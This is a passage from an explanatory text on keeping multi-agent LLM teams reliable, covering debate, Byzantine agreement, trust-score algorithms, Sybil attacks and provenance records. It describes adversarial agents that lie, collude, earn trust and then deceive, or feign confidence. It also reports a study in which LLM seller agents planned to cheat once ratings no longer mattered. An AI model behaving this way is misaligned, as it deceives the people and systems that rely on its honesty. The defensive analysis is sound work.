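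The martingale result depends on agents counting answers without judging them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the average belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with another 2025 proof, by Hu and others, that debate can outperform the initial vote under certain conditions. The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from one another.

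More discussion can also destroy the independence that makes a vote useful. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debating agents with agents that reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing other agents' answers. This controls for the extra chance to think, which complicates the MINT results. Debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point for two models and by less for a third. But it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than private reconsideration did. Over repeated rounds, three debating agents became worth roughly one independent vote, while agents that never communicated stayed substantially more independent.

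The agents often seemed to decide before they reasoned. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they read their peers' messages and made them answer. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that later changed their answer during debate, 65.4 per cent already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3 per cent among those that reconsidered privately. The written argument that followed often justified a choice the agent had already made, so it doesn't count as a separate check.

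Discussion can beat a vote when somebody has the right answer but most of the group doesn't. *When Debate Helps* (2026) calls these cases "recoverable headroom". Suppose that the majority is right on 80 per cent of questions, only a minority is right on 10 per cent, and nobody is right on the rest. If discussion rescues a share $v$ of the minority's right answers and overturns a share $h$ of the majority's, accuracy changes by

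$$0.1\,v-0.8\,h$$

Discussion then helps only if it rescues a correct minority answer more than eight times as readily as it spoils a correct majority one. If misinformation changes the proportions to 30 per cent and 60 per cent, discussion helps as long as $v$ is more than half of $h$. This would explain why debate helped little in ordinary groups but a lot in groups with a misinformed majority.

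Even when at least one member of a group is right on almost every question, the group may not be able to tell which one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, while their majority was right on 84.3 per cent and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. The paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answer, but on questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

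Discussion is therefore most useful when the agent with the right answer can give the others something to check, such as a cell in a spreadsheet. It also helps when each agent has only part of the evidence, as in the turnip puzzle, because counting votes can't combine two halves of an answer. If agents exchange only conclusions, or have all read the same false page, they gain little from another round.

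A team can get some of the benefits of both independent answers and discussion by having every agent record a private answer before it reads anyone else's. If the private answers agree, there is no minority view for discussion to bring out, and the team's effort is better spent consulting a new source. If they differ, the agents can discuss their evidence, and the team can still use the private answers to count how many agents reached the final view on their own.

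## How honest agents can agree when some agents lie

A vote settles a question only if all the agents count the same votes. A liar can prevent that by telling one agent "north" and another "south". Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may do this or anything else. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine generals camped around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger, some are traitors, and the loyal ones must all agree on the same plan.

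Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a simpler problem, in which one general (the commander) sends an order to the rest. A solution must ensure that all loyal recipients follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent. Once the generals can do this, each can take a turn as commander and send out its vote. The loyal generals then all hold the same list of votes and can count it the same way.

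### Why three agents are too few

Suppose that the reader sends the northern division's 2025 revenue to the analyst and the checker, who then compare what they received. The analyst received 50 million, but the checker reports receiving 84 million. If one of the three is lying, there are two possible explanations:

- The reader is honest and sent 50 to both. The checker is lying about what it received.
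- The reader is lying and sent 50 to the analyst and 84 to the checker. The checker is telling the truth.

The analyst sees the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell who is lying and must use the same figure in both. The second condition requires it to use 50 when the reader is honest, so it must also use 50 when the reader lies. The checker is in the same position with the figures swapped, so it must use 84. The two honest agents therefore end up with different figures when the reader lies. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep telling the same lies.

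The same limit applies to larger groups, where agreement with $f$ liars requires at least $3f+1$ agents. To see why, suppose that six agents had a method that tolerated two liars. Three agents could then each simulate two of the six and tolerate one liar among themselves, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit also holds for approximate agreement, such as when the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

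In a group of four agents, the honest ones can agree even if one agent lies. The reader sends its figure to the analyst, the checker and the writer, each of them relays it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three figures it receives. If the reader is honest and the checker lies, the analyst and the writer each have two correct figures and one false one. If the reader is the liar, the other three relay faithfully, so they all hold the same three figures and reach the same result. If no figure has a majority, they use a default fixed in advance.

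The method needs far more messages as the number of possible liars grows. Agreeing on one sender's figure takes 9 messages with four agents and one possible liar, 156 with seven agents and two, and 3,609 with ten agents and three. The method also assumes that every message arrives, that recipients know who sent it, and that they notice when one is missing. Dropped and corrupted messages like those that severely disrupted Zhou and colleagues' sequential and hierarchical workflows would violate the first assumption.

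If some agents can't message each other directly, the group also needs enough separate routes between them. Danny Dolev worked out this requirement, and *The Byzantine Generals*, by Dolev, Lamport and colleagues, combined his results with the original ones. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) states that guaranteeing agreement despite $f$ liars requires a connectivity of at least $2f+1$.

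The reason is similar to the three-agent case. If all the routes between two honest agents pass through $2f$ others and half of those lie, the recipient gets as many false reports as true ones. One more honest route gives the true reports a majority. A ring has a connectivity of 2, so a single liar can prevent agreement even in a ring of a thousand agents.

### What a signature can prove

Both limits depend on the liar's ability to misreport what another agent said. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem becomes much easier if agents can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. In the three-agent case, the checker could no longer attribute an invented figure of 84 million to the reader, because it would have to show the analyst a copy with the reader's signature. If the reader signed both 50 million and 84 million, the analyst and the checker would exchange copies and see the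 contradiction. They could then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as ignoring the reader.

If agents sign their messages, the honest ones can agree no matter how many others lie, as long as messages can travel between any two honest agents without passing through a liar. Three agents are then enough to tolerate one liar.

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't prove that the message is true. The reader in the team of five could misread the spreadsheet, sign the figure of 84 million and send it to everybody. The signatures would be valid and the copies would match, but the team would still name the wrong growth rate. An agent that believes a planted document will also sign the false claim.

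### Discarding the extremes

The generals' method requires agents to relay messages and keep track of the routes they take. LeBlanc and colleagues study a much simpler rule for agents that hold numerical opinions and hear only from their neighbours. Their rule modifies ordinary averaging, in which a single agent that ignores its neighbours can eventually pull everyone to its own opinion.

Under the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR) rule, each agent assumes that at most $F$ of its neighbours are liars. In every round, it discards the $F$ highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values, including its own.

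Suppose five agents all hear one another. Four honest agents start at 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, and a liar reports 1.0. With $F=1$ and equal weights, the first round goes as follows.

| Honest agent's value | Values it discards | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.3125 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 and 1.00 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 and 1.00 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.35 |
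| 0.40 | 0.20 and 1.00 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.35 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.04 in one round. If the liar stays at 1.0, the honest agents converge on 0.35. With ordinary averaging, all four honest agents would have moved to 0.45 in the first round, above every honest starting value, and would have kept moving towards 1.0.

The rule always keeps honest agents within the range of their own starting values, but a liar can still affect where in that range they converge. If the liar in this example reported 0 instead of 1.0, they would converge on about 0.28. The average of the honest starting values is 0.3125, so the liar can shift the result in either direction by a few hundredths. The rule also discards honest values, and in this example three of the four agents ignored the honest report of 0.2.

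### Well-connected networks that fail

Staying within the honest range doesn't guarantee that the agents agree. To guarantee agreement, LeBlanc and colleagues use a property called $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. The honest agents will agree if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust.

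To see why, suppose that the honest agents have split into a high camp and a low camp. Robustness ensures that some agent in one of the camps has at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside its own camp. At most $F$ of these neighbours are liars, so at least $F+1$ are honest. If the agent is in the high camp, these honest neighbours all have values below its own. The agent discards at most $F$ of the values below its own, so it keeps at least one honest value, which pulls it away from its camp.

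The five agents in the worked case meet this condition for one liar, because $2F+1$ is 3 when $F$ is 1 and their network is 3-robust. Of any two non-overlapping groups of these agents, at least one has no more than two members, and each of those members has at least three neighbours outside the group.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. LeBlanc and colleagues also restate an exact condition found by Vaidya and others. If there are at most $F$ liars in total, the honest agents alone must form an $(F+1)$-robust network. When everyone can hear everyone, the minimum is $3F+1$ agents, as in the generals problem.

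In sparser networks, the filter can require much more than the generals' method does. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent is linked to everyone else in its own group and to two agents in the other. The network has a connectivity of 5, which meets Dolev's requirement for two liars. If one group starts at 0.2, the other starts at 0.8, and $F$ is 2, every agent discards the two values from the other group. The remaining values all equal its own, so its value never changes, even if all eight agents are honest.

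Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) describe a more extreme case in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*. Two groups of 50 agents are each fully linked internally, and each agent has one link to a counterpart in the other group, which gives the network a connectivity of 50. But even with $F=1$, each agent discards its counterpart's value, so the two groups' values stay apart. This happens because the filter uses only what an agent's immediate neighbours report, whereas connectivity counts routes through the whole network. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the stricter condition as the trade-off for a rule that is easy to compute.

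Zhang and colleagues found that robustness and connectivity nearly coincide in several common types of random network, so such failures may be rare in networks without a strong group structure. But a company could easily create such a structure by connecting two close-knit teams through a few contacts. Testing a large network for robustness is hard because the number of possible pairs of groups grows exponentially with the size of the network, and no fast general method is known.

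Building a robust network is easier than testing whether an existing one is robust. A designer can start with five fully connected agents and link each new agent to at least three existing ones, which keeps the network 3-robust however large it grows. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the same kind of structure determines whether an idea can spread when agents accept it only after hearing it from several sources. The links that carry honest values between groups may therefore also help false claims of this kind spread.

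### Leaving the agreement to language models

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement without following a fixed rule. The agents ran Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B in groups of 4, 8 or 16, and each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. They had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of their starting numbers, and none had a reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice to all the others, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds had voted to stop.

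Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without liars ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time and the smaller one 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. This is a poor result for an easy task, since the group would agree after one exchange if every agent switched to the lowest number it had heard.

Warning agents about liars made valid agreement less likely when there were none. Qwen3-14B groups reached it in 75.4 per cent of runs when the instructions didn't mention liars, and in 59.1 per cent when they said that some might be present. The warning that helped agents resist false passages in the experiments by Becker and colleagues may therefore hinder agents that have nothing to check and just need to coordinate.

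Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Success fell sharply with even one liar, usually because the group ran out of time. It rarely settled on an invalid result. The stopping rule contributed to the timeouts, since all eight honest agents had to vote to stop when four liars voted to continue. The liars were also weaker than those in the generals problem, because they had to send everyone the same message.

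These were small models from a single family, and larger ones would probably do better, but a team has little reason to rely on conversation for what a few lines of ordinary code can guarantee. The language models can supply the proposals while the software exchanges and counts them and determines when to stop.

### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) put language models inside a fixed protocol called CP-WBFT. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, they report that it can tolerate six Byzantine agents out of seven, far beyond the usual limit of two. Each agent gets a confidence score and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher. The system then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, agents state their own confidence, while in the other, a small program trained on examples of right and wrong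 answers estimates it from the model's internal activity.

With the internal estimates and a complete graph, the agents' average accuracy rose from 14.3 to 100 per cent on both maths and safety questions. But the six "Byzantine" agents ran on a weaker model than the seventh and otherwise followed the protocol, without trying to deceive anyone. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one tended to get them wrong. The starting accuracy of 14.3 per cent is one in seven, so on average only one agent was right. The experiment shows that the system can find the one competent agent on such questions, but it doesn't overturn the limit on liars.

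Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested CP-WBFT against an adversary that claims complete confidence in its wrong answers. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores what agents say about themselves. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own from 0 to 1. It discards up to $F$ of the neighbours' answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest, and then revises its answer using the rest. This adapts the filter of LeBlanc and colleagues to text by using quality scores instead of numerical opinions. Agents discard only low-scoring answers because a high quality score is not a reason to reject an answer.

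The table shows the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after six rounds on a complete graph of seven agents. In the last row, three agents were adversaries. In the other rows, one was an adversary and two were honest agents running a weaker model.

| Questions | Stronger model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
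| Commonsense170k (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 (maths competition) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (maths competition) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

CP-WBFT failed badly because the adversary could set its own score. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented most of the damage, and the weaker honest agents gained 3 to 13 percentage points in accuracy. But the stronger agents became less accurate in four of the five tests, so they would usually have done better to ignore the others.

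The HMMT-25 result shows this most clearly. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, a majority of the seven, all started with the right answer to every problem. A simple vote before any discussion would have been right every time, whereas the majority after six rounds was right 93 per cent of the time. The vote would also have needed only seven language model calls per problem, compared with 91 for Self-Anchored Consensus.

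The method's theoretical guarantees are also weaker than the numerical filter's. Lee and colleagues require only an $(F+1)$-robust network, which let them set $F$ to 3 with seven agents. They prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent, and that filtering doesn't split the network into isolated pieces. Neither property guarantees that the agents will agree or be right.

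The outcome then depends on the scores. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. An adversary can't report a false score for itself, but it writes the text that its neighbours score. In the tests, the adversary only repeated a weak model's answers. A more skilful one could try to make its answer look convincing, as Xie and colleagues did when they greatly increased the spread of a false claim by presenting it as verified.

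Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, address weaknesses in the many protocols where a leader proposes an answer for the others to accept or reject. If the leader is Byzantine, the round is wasted, and several bad leaders in a row cause a long delay. The group may also accept an honest leader's mediocre answer when another agent had a better one. Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents all propose answers, and evaluator agents score them. Lee and colleagues object that it needs every evaluator to hear from every worker, and that its way of combining scores works poorly when the evaluators' scores vary widely.

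### When everyone agrees on a falsehood

The older theory fits language models poorly. The filter needs values that it can put in order, but paragraphs have no meaningful order. Majority voting needs identical answers, while two agents can give the same answer in different words, or reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. Designers can avoid these problems by asking for a number or a choice from a list, though they then lose the explanation. They can also score the answers, but then they have to trust the scorer.

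Agents can still use the generals' method to make sure they all received the same text, since software can compare two copies exactly. However, Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting in reliable computers assumes that working processors given the same input will produce the same output. Language models often produce different outputs from the same input because their software usually picks words partly at random, so two honest copies of a model can read the same report and reach different conclusions.

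The limits on the number of liars also apply to honest mistakes, because a wrong answer counts towards the limit whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Suppose that seven agents are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and the protocol tolerates two faulty agents. If their errors are independent, three or more are wrong at once only 2.6 per cent of the time. If the agents are instead all right or all wrong together half the time, as in the simple model of correlated votes, this rises to 6.3 per cent. When all seven have taken their answer from the same false page, the protocol can't correct the error because no agent has the right answer.

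Even a protocol that works perfectly guarantees only agreement. If the reader honestly reports 84 million to everyone, all the agents use that figure, which meets both of the generals' conditions. The filter would also end at 84 million if every honest agent started with that value. In the game Berdoz and colleagues designed, a result counted as valid if it matched some honest agent's starting number, and those numbers were random.

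Lamport and colleagues noted in 1982 that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals problem only ensures that all the processors use the same ones. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. Similarly, three agents in the team of five could open the spreadsheet separately, preferably with different tools, so that a tool that mishandles the header cell doesn't mislead all of them. The team would still need an agreement protocol, because otherwise a liar could give the analyst one set of readings and the writer another.

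## How trust scores and provenance records decide whom to believe

An agreement protocol can make a whole team use the same revenue figure, but it gives no reason to prefer one source to another. To choose between sources, an agent can use a trust score, which summarizes a source's past conduct, or a provenance record, which gives the history of the claim itself.

### Trust at second hand

Suppose the writer in the team of five needs an exchange rate from an outside agent it has never dealt with. The checker has used that agent before and recommends it. If the writer gives the checker's recommendations a weight of 0.8 and the checker gives the outside agent 0.7, a simple rule for transitive trust multiplies the two, so the writer gives the outside agent 0.56. Trust calculated this way weakens as the chain gets longer, so four links at 0.8 leave 0.41.

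The weight of 0.8 that the writer gives the checker must reflect how reliable the checker's recommendations are, not how accurate its arithmetic is. A checker that never makes a calculation error could still be a poor judge of other agents, or could be colluding with a dishonest one. If a system uses one score for both kinds of trust, an agent can gain influence by doing good work and then use it to get bad recommendations accepted.

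### EigenTrust, step by step

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed a trust score for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered requests with fake or infected files. They used the same score to judge a peer's files and its ratings of other peers, because they expected peers that share genuine files to give honest ratings too.

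Each agent starts from its own dealings. Its local rating of another agent, $s_{ij}$, is the number of satisfactory transactions minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. It then sets negative ratings to zero and divides the rest by their sum:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(s_{ik},0)}$$

An agent with ratings of 9, 1 and −4 for three peers therefore gives them normalised scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Normalisation stops an attacker from giving its friends a million points each, but it loses information. The peer rated −4 gets the same zero as a stranger, and a score of 0.9 doesn't show whether a peer is excellent or merely better than the others.

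Next, the agent asks the peers it trusts for their own shares, and weights each answer by its trust in the peer that gave it. Each further round brings in peers one step further away and multiplies the trust values by the matrix of shares again, until the values converge to one global score per agent. An agent therefore scores highly if highly scored agents trust it. The same calculation gives each agent's influence in DeGroot's averaging model.

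Colluders can exploit the repeated multiplication. Suppose two honest agents give each other 90 per cent of their trust and the remaining 10 per cent to a colluding pair, perhaps because the pair has served them well a few times. The colluders rate only each other. In every round, a tenth of the honest agents' remaining trust flows to the colluders and none flows back, so the colluders eventually have all of it.

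EigenTrust's correction is to return a share $a$ of all trust in every round to agents that the designers trusted in advance:

$$t_j(n+1)=(1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i(n)+a\,p_j$$

Here $t_j(n)$ is agent $j$'s score after $n$ rounds, and $p_j$ is its share of the advance trust. If $a$ is 0.2 and the designers trusted the two honest agents in advance, the honest agents' combined score $h$ settles where

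$$h=0.8\times0.9\,h+0.2\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{0.2}{0.28}\approx0.71$$

The colluders get the other 29 per cent. The table shows their share after each round if the honest agents start with all the trust.

| Round | No correction | $a=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 27.5% |
| Long run | 100% | 28.6% |

The colluders still end up with nearly three times the share that the honest agents gave them directly. Raising $a$ to 0.5 would cut their share to 9 per cent, but the scores would depend more on whom the designers chose to trust in advance and less on the agents' experience. If the designers had chosen badly and split the advance trust equally between the honest agents and the colluders, the colluders would end up with 64 per cent even with $a$ at 0.2.

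Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which colluders made up 40 per cent of the peers. About 87 per cent of downloads were fake when peers chose sources at random, and about 10 per cent when they used the trust scores. Honest peers' mistakes alone would have made 5 per cent of downloads bad. In the secure version of the system, several other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so an attacker can't simply report a high score for itself as it could in CP-WBFT.

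These results depend on the simulated users recognising a fake file once they had it. The team of five has no such feedback, because none of its agents notices that the figure of 84 million is wrong. They would all give the reader a good rating for it, which would raise the reader's score.

### Why distrust doesn't simply multiply

Suppose the writer distrusts the analyst, and the analyst distrusts an outside agent. Multiplying their two negative trust scores gives a positive one, so the writer would trust the outside agent, treating an enemy's enemy as a friend. That makes sense if the analyst is a liar trying to discredit honest agents. But if the analyst is merely careless, and the outside agent is so unreliable that even the analyst noticed, the writer should distrust the outside agent strongly.

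Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, describe both readings and don't claim that either is always right. They also point out that multiplying along the chain gives an odd result when A trusts B, B trusts C and C distrusts A, because A ends up distrusting itself.

The researchers tested 81 combinations of methods on data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and marked other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. The data covered about 130,000 users and 840,000 ratings, of which 85 per cent expressed trust. With each combination, the researchers hid one rating at a time and tried to predict it from the rest.

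The best method passed trust along many links but distrust along only one, so that users ignored the judgments of anyone they distrusted. It got 6.4 per cent of predictions wrong, compared with 7.7 per cent for ignoring distrust and 7.9 per cent for multiplying it along the chain, with the other settings unchanged. Always predicting trust would have been wrong only 15 per cent of the time, so the researchers also used a test set with equal numbers of trusted and distrusted users. On that set, the best method had an error rate of 14.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always predicting trust.

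Chains of recommendations thus predict people's opinions of one another quite well. The test doesn't measure whether those opinions were correct, since a correct prediction that a user trusts a popular liar would count as a success.

Trust and distrust can also coexist. A manager may trust an analyst's calculations but distrust its forecasts. Khanjanianpak and Lin (2026), in *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*, give each relationship a degree of trust $\tau$ and a degree of distrust $\delta$, both between 0 and 1, and compute two quantities from them:

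$$T=\tau-\delta\qquad\qquad U=\tau+\delta-1$$

$T$ is net trust and $U$ measures contradiction. An agent trusted at 0.9 and distrusted at 0.6 has the same net trust, 0.3, as one trusted at 0.3 and distrusted at 0. But $U$ is 0.5 for the first agent, which inspires mixed feelings, and −0.7 for the second, which is nearly a stranger. In the model, agents listen to a neighbour only if $T$ is above one threshold and $U$ is below another.

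In simulations of up to 5,000 agents, strict thresholds left the group divided, and very strict ones stopped opinions from changing. A strict limit on contradiction, $U$, can exclude the most trusted neighbours, because distrust in the model falls as trust rises, but usually by less, so these neighbours also have the highest $U$. In one set of runs, the best-connected agents were the most trusted and held strongly positive opinions, but the low limit on $U$ excluded many of them, and the group settled on a negative opinion. The simulated opinions had no right answer, so the results don't show which thresholds would keep out falsehoods.

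### One attacker with many identities

Votes, trust scores and agreement protocols all count identities, and an attacker may have more than one. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this problem and argued that a large open network can't prevent it without an authority that vouches for identities.

The network could make each newcomer prove it has its own resources, for example by solving a hard computational puzzle. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to solve, so an attacker with a thousand times that member's computing power can pass as a thousand members. The network also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, register, and use the same computer to solve the next one under a new name.

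Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't stop an attacker from gaining extra identities. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker that already has five identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest member can gain extra identities if members don't coordinate their tests of newcomers. For example, it can approach 100 honest members in groups of five, using a different name with each group, and get 20 identities accepted.

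EigenTrust limits part of the damage. In the worked case, the colluders' 29 per cent depends only on how much trust the honest agents give them, so splitting into two thousand identities would not increase it. Its weak point is how it treats newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues found that if users always download from the most trusted peer, one peer ends up handling almost every request it can answer and new peers never get a chance. They therefore had users pick from the peers with no trust 10 per cent of the time. An attacker can fill this group with new identities and discard each one after sending a single bad file, while honest newcomers are so outnumbered that they rarely get to prove themselves.

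Kamvar and colleagues suggest making it harder to join a network, for instance by setting a puzzle that a person can solve but a computer can't. That would help little in a network whose honest members are programs. Douceur's alternative is an identity authority, which can be indirect, such as the organisation that allocates internet addresses. A company running its own agents can issue their identities, so the problem is most serious where agents from many owners interact.

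### Agents that earn trust and then lie

An attacker with a single identity can behave well until its trust score is high enough to be useful. In experiments by Abedini and colleagues, an attacker answered the practice questions correctly and lied afterwards, which made using frozen trust scores worse than using no trust scores.

Kamvar and colleagues tested a milder version in which colluders sometimes sent good files. The colluders did most harm when they did so half the time, which made 28 per cent of all downloads fake. In another version, some colluders acted as "spies", which sent only good files but gave all their trust to partners that sent only fake ones. With spies, the group had to upload about 400 good files to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each colluder mixed good and fake files. Spies could not be detected from the files they sent, because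 only their recommendations were dishonest. A separate score for recommendations would lower a spy's influence each time an agent it had recommended turned out to be bad.

*DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for language-model teams, treats trust as an estimate of the probability that an agent will behave well. It makes trust slow to gain and quick to lose by giving bad behaviour much more weight than good. In a hypothetical example, an agent's trust is its good points divided by all its points, and it starts with one good point and one bad. If each good action adds one point, its trust after 20 good actions is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. If a bad action counts for 20 points, a single one lowers trust to 21/42, or 50 per cent, and the agent then needs 420 more good actions to return to 21/22.

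The same rule also heavily penalises honest agents that make mistakes. With these weights, an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time collects 19 good points and 20 bad ones in every 20 actions, so its trust settles at about 49 per cent. *DynaTrust* reserves its largest penalties for confirmed unsafe behaviour, which helps only if the system can distinguish an attack from a hallucination.

The threat of a lower trust score doesn't deter an agent that doesn't expect to need the score again. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market in which language-model sellers had reputations to protect, and examined their reasoning for signs that they planned to abuse the system. Without being told to, every seller planned to cheat at the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. Only 16.2 per cent showed an intention to exploit the delay before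 bad conduct lowers a score. These figures measure plans rather than completed frauds, and a market with a known end encourages such planning. Still, they suggest that a score is least reliable just before an agent leaves.

Rare lies are also hard to deter. Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust can't stop a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred requests and a good file otherwise. The peer would have an excellent trust score, even though the harm from one virus might outweigh the benefit of the 99 good files.

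### A credibility score for a team of language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested whether a team can learn whom to trust while it works. Their main experiments used five agents running small models, three of which had instructions to slip subtle errors into their answers. Every agent started with a default score, such as 0.5. After each question, a stronger model (GPT-4o mini) judged the team's answer and estimated how much each agent had contributed to it. The system then updated each score:

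$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}\times(1+\eta\times\text{contribution}\times\text{reward})$$

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the scores change. If $\eta$ is 0.2, the score of an agent responsible for half of a completely wrong answer drops from 0.50 to 0.45. A coordinating model receives the scores when it combines the agents' answers to the next question.

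The scores raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 23 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.2 agents in a chain ordered by credibility, and from 65 to 75.5 per cent for Qwen2.5 agents with randomly chosen links. The lower figure in each case is for the same coordinator working without scores. The paper describes the gains as consistent, but its results include a loss of 7 percentage points for Mistral agents on open-ended research questions.

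A simple majority vote beat the credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the team was adversarial. The adversaries occasionally switched to the right answer during discussion, perhaps because the honest agents persuaded them. The majority could then be right, while the judge sometimes misassigned credit and gave an adversary more weight. More determined liars would probably have made the vote much less accurate, and they might have fooled the judge as well.

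The method also depends heavily on that judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the small Llama 3.2 model as judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent. On 50 programming tasks, which even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the team with credibility scores solved 12 to 16 per cent, while a single Llama 3.2 agent solved 32 per cent before communicating with other agents.

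Each round requires two calls to the judge, one to grade the answer and one to divide the credit. Longer discussions take more computation and may exceed the judge's input limit, in which case the system has to summarise them and may lose details. Ebrahimi and colleagues also acknowledge that a judge good enough to make the scores reliable might be better used to answer the questions itself. The method makes most sense when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

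### Following a claim to its source

Even an accurate trust score rates only the sender of a message, and an honest sender can pass on someone else's falsehood. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that attackers can use poorly rated agents to feed false content to highly rated ones, whose recommendations people then accept. A provenance record lets the recipient see where the content came from before it reached the sender.

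To be useful, the record has to link each claim to whatever it rests on. In the team of five, it might look like this:

| Claim | Made by | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Northern revenue was 48 million in 2024 | Reader | Spreadsheet, cell B7 |
| 2. Northern revenue was 84 million in 2025 | Reader | Spreadsheet, cell D7 |
| 3. Northern revenue grew by 75 per cent | Analyst | Claims 1 and 2 |
| 4. The growth calculation is correct | Checker | Claims 1 and 2 |
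| 5. The northern division grew fastest | Writer | Claim 3 and the other divisions' growth |

Anyone who doubts the answer can trace it back from claim 5 to cell D7, open the spreadsheet and see that the column holds targets for 2026. Checking one cell is far less work than repeating the whole job, and it would catch an error that the checker missed when recalculating.

The record also shows how many independent sources support a claim. Three agents endorse the growth figure, but all three endorsements trace back to the same two cells and the same reader, so they count as one source. If another agent had taken the revenue from the printed annual report, there would be two. Counting this way would have helped the agent that accepted the fake Xiaomi wristband, because all its apparent confirmations originated with the fabricator. It would also have been more precise than the blanket instruction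 against double counting that Shao and colleagues tested, because software with access to the record can merge copies and keep independent reports separate.

Different origins can still share an error, as when two agents use the same faulty tool to read different files. An attacker can also invent origins by publishing the same lie on ten websites under ten names, so counting origins requires some protection against false identities. Counting origins also doesn't settle a conflict between witnesses. In the turnip puzzle, tracing the messages back would have led to one honest witness and one liar, but the agents would have known that the liar's account had no more support than the other, however often they had repeated it.

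### Withdrawing what a false claim supported

If the reader discovers its mistake, correcting claim 2 isn't enough, because the analyst's growth figure may already be in the planner's notes. With a provenance record, software can follow the links forwards from claim 2 and withdraw claims 3 and 4, which rest on it, and then claim 5. Claim 1 stays because it comes from a separate cell. The software can also alert any agent that acted on a withdrawn claim, such as a planner that moved budget to the northern division.

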